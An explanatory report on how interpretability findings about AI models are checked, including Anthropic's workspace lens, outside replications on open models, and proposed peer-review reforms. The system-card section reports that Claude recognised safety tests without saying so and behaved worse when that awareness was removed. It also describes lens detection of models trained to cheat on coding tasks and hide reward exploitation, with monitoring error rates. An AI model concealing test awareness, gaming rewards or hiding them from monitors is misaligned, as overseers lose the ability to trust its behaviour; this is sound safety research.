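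They describe many differences between the model's workspace and the brain's, such as the model's lack of a body and of lasting memory of events. Two points in their first draft led Anthropic's researchers to add analyses. The first was that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown that information enters the model's workspace suddenly and completely, as it does in people. In the new analysis, the model switched quickly to one reading of ambiguous evidence. The second was that the workspace seemed to hold about 25 concepts, while human working memory holds three or four items. In the analysis added for this point, those 25 concepts amounted to about six separate ideas.

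Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. Few people are better qualified to judge the comparison, but they also have an obvious interest in a finding that supports their theory. In the second commentary, four researchers on AI consciousness consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these doubts, but it also chose the commentators, so their approval counts for less than approval from reviewers an independent editor had picked.

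#### A replication by a competitor

The third commentary is by Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Anthropic sent him an advance draft, and he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen | Nanda's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
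| Changing what the model reports by swapping one concept for another | Weak effect in the expected direction | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success | Replicated |
| Finding hidden intermediate words in multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors | Success | Replicated |
| The same for word associations | Low scores | Replicated, because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked higher |
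| The same for facts that take two steps | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step | The questions were probably too easy |
| The same for poetry and arithmetic | Failure | Perhaps an experimenter's error or a weaker model |

The two-step facts matter most because they can distinguish between two explanations. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might work out "France" and then use that to find "Paris". Or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital, without any intermediate step. If the model works in steps, swapping "France" for another country in the middle layers should change the answer more effectively than swapping "Paris" for another capital. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude, and Nanda says their follow-up experiments ruled out the rival explanation. In Qwen, swapping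 the answer always worked better.

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. His explanations for the weaker results are sensible, and anyone can assess them because he published the failures. But when a replicator uses a different, less capable model, nearly every failure can be explained without faulting the original paper, so it is hard to tell which results would have counted against it.

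The method is easy to test. Anthropic released its code and prompts, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. According to Nanda, ten passages work almost as well as 1,000. His team also tried the lens on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using four passages, which took about an hour on eight data-centre processors. Outsiders can therefore easily check whether the lens gives sensible results on open models, but they can't check whether Anthropic's readings from Claude are right.

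### What companies choose to publish

Companies do publish results that count against their own methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted on LessWrong about negative results from using SAEs for practical tasks, after the field had put much work into them. OpenAI reported that most of its neuron descriptions scored poorly. Publishing the results themselves probably helped, given how conferences judge the originality of negative results.

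Gurnee and colleagues also published some findings that might reflect badly on Claude's developer. For example, Claude sometimes recognised that it was in a safety test without saying so, and removing the relevant representations could lead it to behave harmfully.

These examples show that companies publish some awkward results, but not how many they hold back. Suppose a safety method works in five of a company's 20 tests. If the company publishes four of the successes and five of the failures, the method appears to work 44% of the time instead of 25%. Readers may also trust the company more because it has published more failures than successes.

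The published papers also don't show why someone approved them. A manager might check whether the evidence is good, whether a competitor could use the method, or whether the result would embarrass the company, and only the first check enforces an evidence standard. Anthropic's acknowledgements don't show how Google DeepMind or OpenAI makes such decisions.

Employment contracts might suppress criticism too. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has faced complaints on social media about agreements that restrict employees from disparaging it, and Anthropic faced a similar controversy earlier. Such complaints are poor evidence of what the contracts forbid, and an employee could have many other reasons for not criticising a colleague's paper. But outsiders who don't know the terms can't assume that an employee who stays silent about a paper approves of it.

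### Testing a claim about Claude on Llama

Lindsey's 2025 introspection experiments show how hard it is to check a finding about a closed model. In one experiment, he inserted a concept into a Claude model's activity and counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer in which it immediately said that it noticed something and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse, and models with only their initial training on text showed no such ability.

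The forum author ran 400 trials with an inserted concept on Llama 3.1 405B and got no strict successes. Another 80 trials without an inserted concept produced no false alarms. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. Lindsey had found a range of strengths in between at which Claude could name the concept and still write coherently.

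Four hundred failures sounds decisive, but they covered two concepts at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, which leaves 20 trials for each combination. If Llama had succeeded 20% of the time in one of these combinations, the chance of seeing no success there would have been

0.8²⁰ = 1.2%

With a success rate of 5%, the chance of seeing no successes would have been 36%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a success rate like Claude's in these combinations, but much weaker evidence against a lower one. Using only two concepts is a bigger limitation. If Llama could reliably detect a fifth of all concepts and none of the rest, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time (0.8²). These two had worked on Claude, but they might still be difficult for Llama. The author also tried other layers and finer steps in strength without success, and could only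 afford to run the experiment with Llama at reduced numerical precision.

Even a perfect experiment on Llama wouldn't settle what happens in Claude. Lindsey's results are compatible with at least three claims: that any large enough model can introspect after being trained as an assistant, that Anthropic's version of this training produces the ability, or that only the most capable Claude models have it. A failure to find introspection in Llama counts heavily against the first claim but hardly at all against the other two. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus, so outsiders don't know whether Llama was large enough for a fair comparison.

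Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the tests in which other large open models detected an insertion but couldn't identify the concept. Their result supports part of Lindsey's claim. It also shows why a strict score of zero can be misleading, since a model that detected every insertion but never identified the right concept would score the same as one that detected none.

The researcher who ran the Llama experiment tentatively concluded that Anthropic's training was responsible. A reader pointed to work on open models that attributes apparent introspection to changes in the model's uncertainty and to hints leaked from the context. The researcher replied that those experiments included no Anthropic model, and that only someone at Anthropic could run the decisive one. The reader agreed, and neither of them could run it. Ronge and colleagues, who tested steering on a smaller Llama model, couldn't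 run it either.

Lindsey could compare Claude models at different stages of training, which gives better evidence about the cause than anything outsiders can get from Llama. His employer has good reason to give its own researchers that access and less reason to give it to a critic.

### Interpretability evidence in system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a new model. Nanda hopes to see results from the Jacobian lens in Anthropic's future cards, and would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models. Someone may then rely on lens results from a closed model when deciding whether it is safe to release, and that use calls for stricter checks than a research paper does.

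Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest what a card might report. They tested the lens on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks, using 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare four stages of its training. In the three stages after the problematic training began, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked highly as the model started its answer, which hardly ever happened in the normal model. In a second model, trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to hide this, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions. The logit lens, an older method, showed neither word.

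Nanda was not particularly impressed by the first result, because he thinks that kind of misalignment is easy to detect. He was very impressed by the second, but he warns that narrow training can leave unusually strong traces in a model, so the lens might work less well on a model that became deceptive by accident.

A card would also need to report how often the lens raises false alarms. Even if none of the 40 prompts had triggered one in the normal model, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 conversations, one of which is deceptive, and the lens flags 1% of the harmless ones. The company would have to read about 100 false alarms to find the deceptive one. That might be acceptable in an investigation, where people follow up each lead, but a flag alone would be very weak evidence of deception.

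A reading that shows no problem is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the workspace will catch every dangerous plan. Practised behaviour can bypass the workspace, and the lens can miss a concept that has no single word in the model's vocabulary. If a card reported that the lens had found no sign of deception, readers would need to know how often the lens misses deception.

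In one test of whether a model knows that it is being tested, Gurnee and colleagues removed representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" and saw more harmful behaviour. They took this as a sign that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that the removal may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is fake, which would itself change what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real, since the model originally behaved well even when it didn't mention the test. A checker could remove representations of an equal number of unrelated words and compare the results, and could look separately at answers that never mention testing.

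Evaluators who can only send Claude messages can't run any of these checks, which require access to its internal activity and preferably to versions from earlier in its training. Nanda, Lederman and Mahowald worked on open models, and the Llama experiment also used an open model, while Dehaene and Naccache relied on Anthropic for new analyses of Claude. Developers who cite interpretability evidence in a system card should therefore state whether anyone outside the company examined the model's activity, chose the prompts or reran the analysis. If nobody did, only employees of the company that wants to release the model have checked the evidence.

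## New reviewing arrangements proposed or tried

Most reviewers are unpaid, readers seldom see reviews of rejected papers, and authors who disagree with reviewers can submit elsewhere. Organisers have begun to change this. A 2025 conference offered to pay its reviewers, ICLR publishes authors' names even when it rejects their papers, and TMLR limits how much each person can submit. A new journal plans to pay reviewers and publish summaries of their opinions, and Lan and colleagues have proposed a permanent public platform for criticism.

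### Paid reviews

ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), offered $200 for a useful review of a paper for its proceedings and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by turning the review discussion into a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The founders of the Alignment Journal, who ran the experiment, put the cost per paper at about

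2.5 reviews × $300 + $100 = $850

If every review was at least useful, an average of $300 means that about half were excellent.

The founders wrote up their first impressions before paying the reviewers or asking for their views on the scheme. Reviewers submitted their initial reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference, perhaps because the payment covered only the review and not the later discussion, or because the conference deadline had passed. The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but saw very little of this. The pilot had no unpaid comparison group, so it can't establish whether paid reviewers notice missing null baselines more often.

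For the journal, the founders have drafted a more elaborate formula:

pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, and reviewers have four weeks. For a 20-page paper, a standard review earns $500, or $600 if it arrives a week early. An excellent review earns $1,000, plus $200 if it arrives two weeks early and another $300 if the reviewer writes the abstract, for a total of $1,500.

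The formula sensibly rewards quality more than speed. An excellent review of this paper earns an extra $500, or about $150 an hour for the 3.35 hours that Bai and colleagues' judges needed to audit a published project. But the bonus helps only if editors expect an excellent review to include such checks. If they reward long, polished reports instead, reviewers will write those. The page count also leaves out appendices, so a reviewer earns nothing extra for reading them, even though an author may have reported a disappointing null baseline only there.

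The Alignment Journal considers an average of $3,000 a paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That is a good argument for spending this much on careful work, but not on a paper that somebody generated with a language model in an afternoon. Even at ODYSSEY's rate, reviewing the 742 papers that the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop sent to reviewers in 2026 would cost about $630,000.

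Paying reviewers also creates conflicts of interest. An editor who decides which reviews are excellent may favour friends, and reviewers may suspect that positive reviews pay better. A second editor grading the reviews without seeing names would help a little, although people in a small field often recognise each other's opinions. Some reviewers can't take the money, including many government employees and foreign students on education visas. The journal would let them donate it to a charity, but accepts that this is a weaker incentive. It says it will change or scrap the payments if they have perverse effects.

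### The Alignment Journal's other plans

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It has eight senior editors and philanthropic funding for its first year. Its reviewing policies are tentative, and there are no results yet to judge them by.

Under the draft policy, reviewers stay anonymous during the review and the discussion stays confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. A reviewer who approves the deception paper would therefore be publicly associated with it, which should encourage strictness. But the journal acknowledges that a reviewer could unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out. Junior reviewers may also be less frank if they expect the authors to learn their names later.

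Accepted papers would appear with a reviewer abstract of one to three paragraphs. For the deception paper, it could include a warning that the author chose all twenty passages herself and ran neither a null baseline nor a causal test. Readers would see this alongside the author's own abstract, without searching through the reviews. The reviewer abstract should also include a note if the authors have not shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. The journal encourages this sharing but does not require it.

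Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but can withdraw the paper if they can't get it changed. The journal expects editors to work hard to find wording both sides can accept, which gives authors some power to soften criticism. It also requires every submission to be available as a preprint, so a withdrawn paper would stay online without the reviewer's warning.

The Alignment Journal has one rule specifically for interpretability, which the established venues lack. Its editors will reject, without review, papers that report findings about a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". The claim must also remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The deception paper would fail this test, and might fail even with all the missing controls, because it would still be about one feature in one model.

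The rule therefore selects for general claims more than for good evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' work on using explanations to guarantee a network's accuracy seems close to the kind of paper the Alignment Journal is meant to publish. Because of this specialisation, the journal will probably not check most claims about individual circuits and SAE features.

#### AI reviews

The Alignment Journal also plans to have language models look for errors that an editor can quickly verify. At first, only editors would see the results. If the system proved accurate, it could return flagged papers to their authors, who would have to confirm that they had considered the criticism before they could resubmit.

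The best field evidence the journal found on AI reviews comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review. These reviews included no score or recommendation and cost less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in finding technical errors. Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had caught concerns that people would struggle to catch, 49.4% said it had missed things people would catch, and 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

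These opinions don't show how many of the reported errors were real. But an editor can check in a minute or two whether a paper about an SAE feature includes a null baseline, so that narrow check would be a good place to start. The journal would show reviewers an AI report only after they had submitted their own, so that it did not anchor their judgement.

It might also give reviewers private feedback on their drafts, as ICLR did in 2025. The Alignment Journal reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback in that trial revised their reviews, and that people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

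### Names on rejected papers

After review, ICLR makes every submission public with its authors' names, including the papers it rejected. Its organisers argue that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's chairs suggested that other venues adopt this policy.

It is hard to tell how well naming authors deters weak work. ICLR has named them since it began open reviewing, and still decided it needed stricter limits in 2027. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee. Naming alone was evidently not enough, though ICLR might have received even more weak papers without it.

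ICLR's new rules limit each author to 20 papers in total, and to one paper that has no author qualified to review. The 20-paper limit will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The organisers admit that the other limit gives qualified reviewers an incentive to lend their names to work they didn't do. It could also hurt newcomers with several good papers.

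TMLR keeps rejected submissions and their reviews public but lets authors decide whether to reveal their names. Authors who reveal their names can't submit a revised version. For someone who comes across the deception preprint, the reviews are more useful than knowing that its author has had a paper rejected. Names are more useful for spotting people who repeatedly submit poor work, but publishing them could put off a nervous student, who can avoid formal review by posting the paper on LessWrong instead.

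### Submission quotas

Someone involved in running TMLR reported that its single-author papers had increased 13-fold in one year. The starting number may have been small, and the increase doesn't show how many of the papers were bad, but each one needs an editor's attention. TMLR has responded with annual quotas.

A flat limit on papers treats a solo paper and a nine-author paper alike. Splitting the cost of a paper equally between its authors has the opposite problem, because people could submit far more by adding names. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, derived a compromise from a model of how readers assign credit. In this model, the lead author of a paper with a authors gets a share 1/H of the credit, where

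H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

If a paper's cost to each author falls no faster than 1/H, a lead author can't gain total credit by adding names.

TMLR uses a more generous version of the rule. Every author starts the year with a budget of 2, and each paper costs each of its authors

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

The journal wanted people whose papers all have nine authors to be able to submit nine papers a year, which requires p to be about 0.54. The table shows what this value allows. Its last column is calculated from Shah's model of credit.

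| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 2.63 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 3.18 |

Adding names can therefore benefit an author at TMLR, as Shah warns it can for any p below 1. An author with nine papers ready could add eight names to each and get 59% more credit than from two solo papers. But the eight added people would also use up their own submission budgets. Nine people can submit 18 papers between them if each writes alone, but only nine if they all sign every paper. Padding is therefore a danger mainly when the added people were not going to submit anything themselves.

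Reviewers and action editors get twice the quota, which rewards reviewing without paying for it. Desk-rejected papers count too, so the deception paper would use half its author's quota for the year even if an editor rejected it the same day. That gives her a good reason to run the null baseline first, but the quota doesn't require her to, and two careless papers a year would still be within the limit.

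### A public platform for criticism

Lan and colleagues want checking to continue after publication. On their proposed platform, anyone could attach replications, criticisms and negative results to a claim at any time, including results too small for a paper. As an example of what currently gets lost, they cite a LessWrong comment by a researcher who retested the well-known circuit for the Ann and Tom task with a different method and found that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. People who read only the paper on the circuit won't see that comment.

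Guidelines would grow out of these discussions. Someone would propose a rule on its own page, others would post evidence for and against it, and professional auditors could consult the page when they chose their own standards. The paper offers some pitfalls and checks to start with:

| Type of work | Pitfall | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The explanation fails on broader data | Test on counterfactual and held-out inputs |
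| Any | The examples are hand-picked | Use random or complete samples and report failures |
| Any | Nobody tried the method on a random model | Run null baselines |
| Any | The evidence is only correlational | Intervene on the model |
| Probing | The model may not use what the probe finds | Follow up with a causal test |
| Activation patching | The result depends on the second prompt | Try several sets of prompts |
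| SAEs | A feature misses some examples of its concept | Measure how many it misses, and intervene |
| Steering | The effect weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Test on varied benchmarks |

The deception paper falls into the first four pitfalls. The row on SAEs adds the question of how often lying occurs without activating the feature, which even a sceptical reader might forget to ask. Most of these checks are still too vague to enforce. For example, "Run null baselines" doesn't specify which kind.

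The platform would also record what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot. The deception claim might depend on the assumption that a high interpretability score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. Once Heap and colleagues had undermined that assumption, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following it. This would help readers of Chughtai and colleagues' paper on how networks learn group operations, who currently have to find the correction themselves. Researchers will disagree about what a claim depends on, so Lan and colleagues would let them keep rival versions. That seems fair, but it also makes the platform's verdict easier for an author to dismiss.

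One objection is that if a method steers a model well, nobody needs to audit the explanation behind it. Lan and colleagues answer that somebody still has to define "well" and check that the benchmark resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. They are right, but their answer supports careful testing of results more than it supports guidelines about explanations.

To address the worry that standards would discourage new methods, they also propose keeping the guidelines minimal and removing any that turn out to be arbitrary. They add that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice, which largely answers the objection that it is too early for rules. They are less convincing when they cite guidelines in biology, medicine and software as precedents, because the ARRIVE guidelines show that a field can endorse a standard for years without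 much change in its papers.

Participation is the bigger problem. Lan and colleagues say the platform depends on active users and that they haven't gathered any yet. They hope to attract people by offering public portfolios of reviews, replications and partial results, which could help with job applications. Junior researchers often need this credit most but also risk the most by criticising a powerful group under their own names. They may prefer to stay anonymous, and an anonymous review adds nothing to a public portfolio.

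### A place to publish refutations

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations. Critics would get a publication that employers already recognise, whereas employers might ignore a portfolio on a new platform. The track would need rules on conflicts of interest, because the people who know most about a disputed result are often its authors and their rivals. Organisers could ask the original authors for a written reply but give them no vote.

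Critics already have a few places to publish. TMLR accepts reproducibility studies and gives some of them a certificate, provided they add something beyond verification, such as new baselines. It rejects papers that only repeat an existing reproduction. The Alignment Journal says it wants more negative results, including refutations of published work, but its requirement that claims matter beyond any one model could exclude many of them. Someone who found the deception feature in a random network would probably do better at TMLR, which doesn't require the result to be surprising.

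### Authors who never submit

| Arrangement | Status | Rule on evidence | Who checks | What they can see | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Journal | Starting, after the ODYSSEY pilot | Correct claims and rigorous methods | Paid reviewers and editors | The paper and whatever the authors share | Rejection, or a public caveat |
| ICLR's naming policy | In use | Nothing new | The usual reviewers | The same as before | A public record of rejection |
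| TMLR's quotas | In use | Nothing new | A count of each author's papers | Author lists | No more submissions that year |
| Lan and colleagues' platform | Proposed | Guidelines that users develop | Anyone who takes part | Whatever is public | A claim marked as doubtful |

Only the platform could deal with work that nobody submits for review, because critics could attach a failed replication to a forum post or a company's article without the author's permission. The Alignment Journal can invite a forum author or a company to send it a paper, but they can decline. Quotas and public rejections could even lead more people to skip review and post on a forum or their own website.

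None of the four arrangements would give outsiders the model access they need to rerun an experiment on Claude. The Alignment Journal counts it against a paper if others can't easily reproduce the work, which is reasonable but puts findings about closed models at a disadvantage. A company can publish such a finding on its own website the same day, so it has little reason to accept that disadvantage unless customers, regulators or its own researchers start to insist on outside review.
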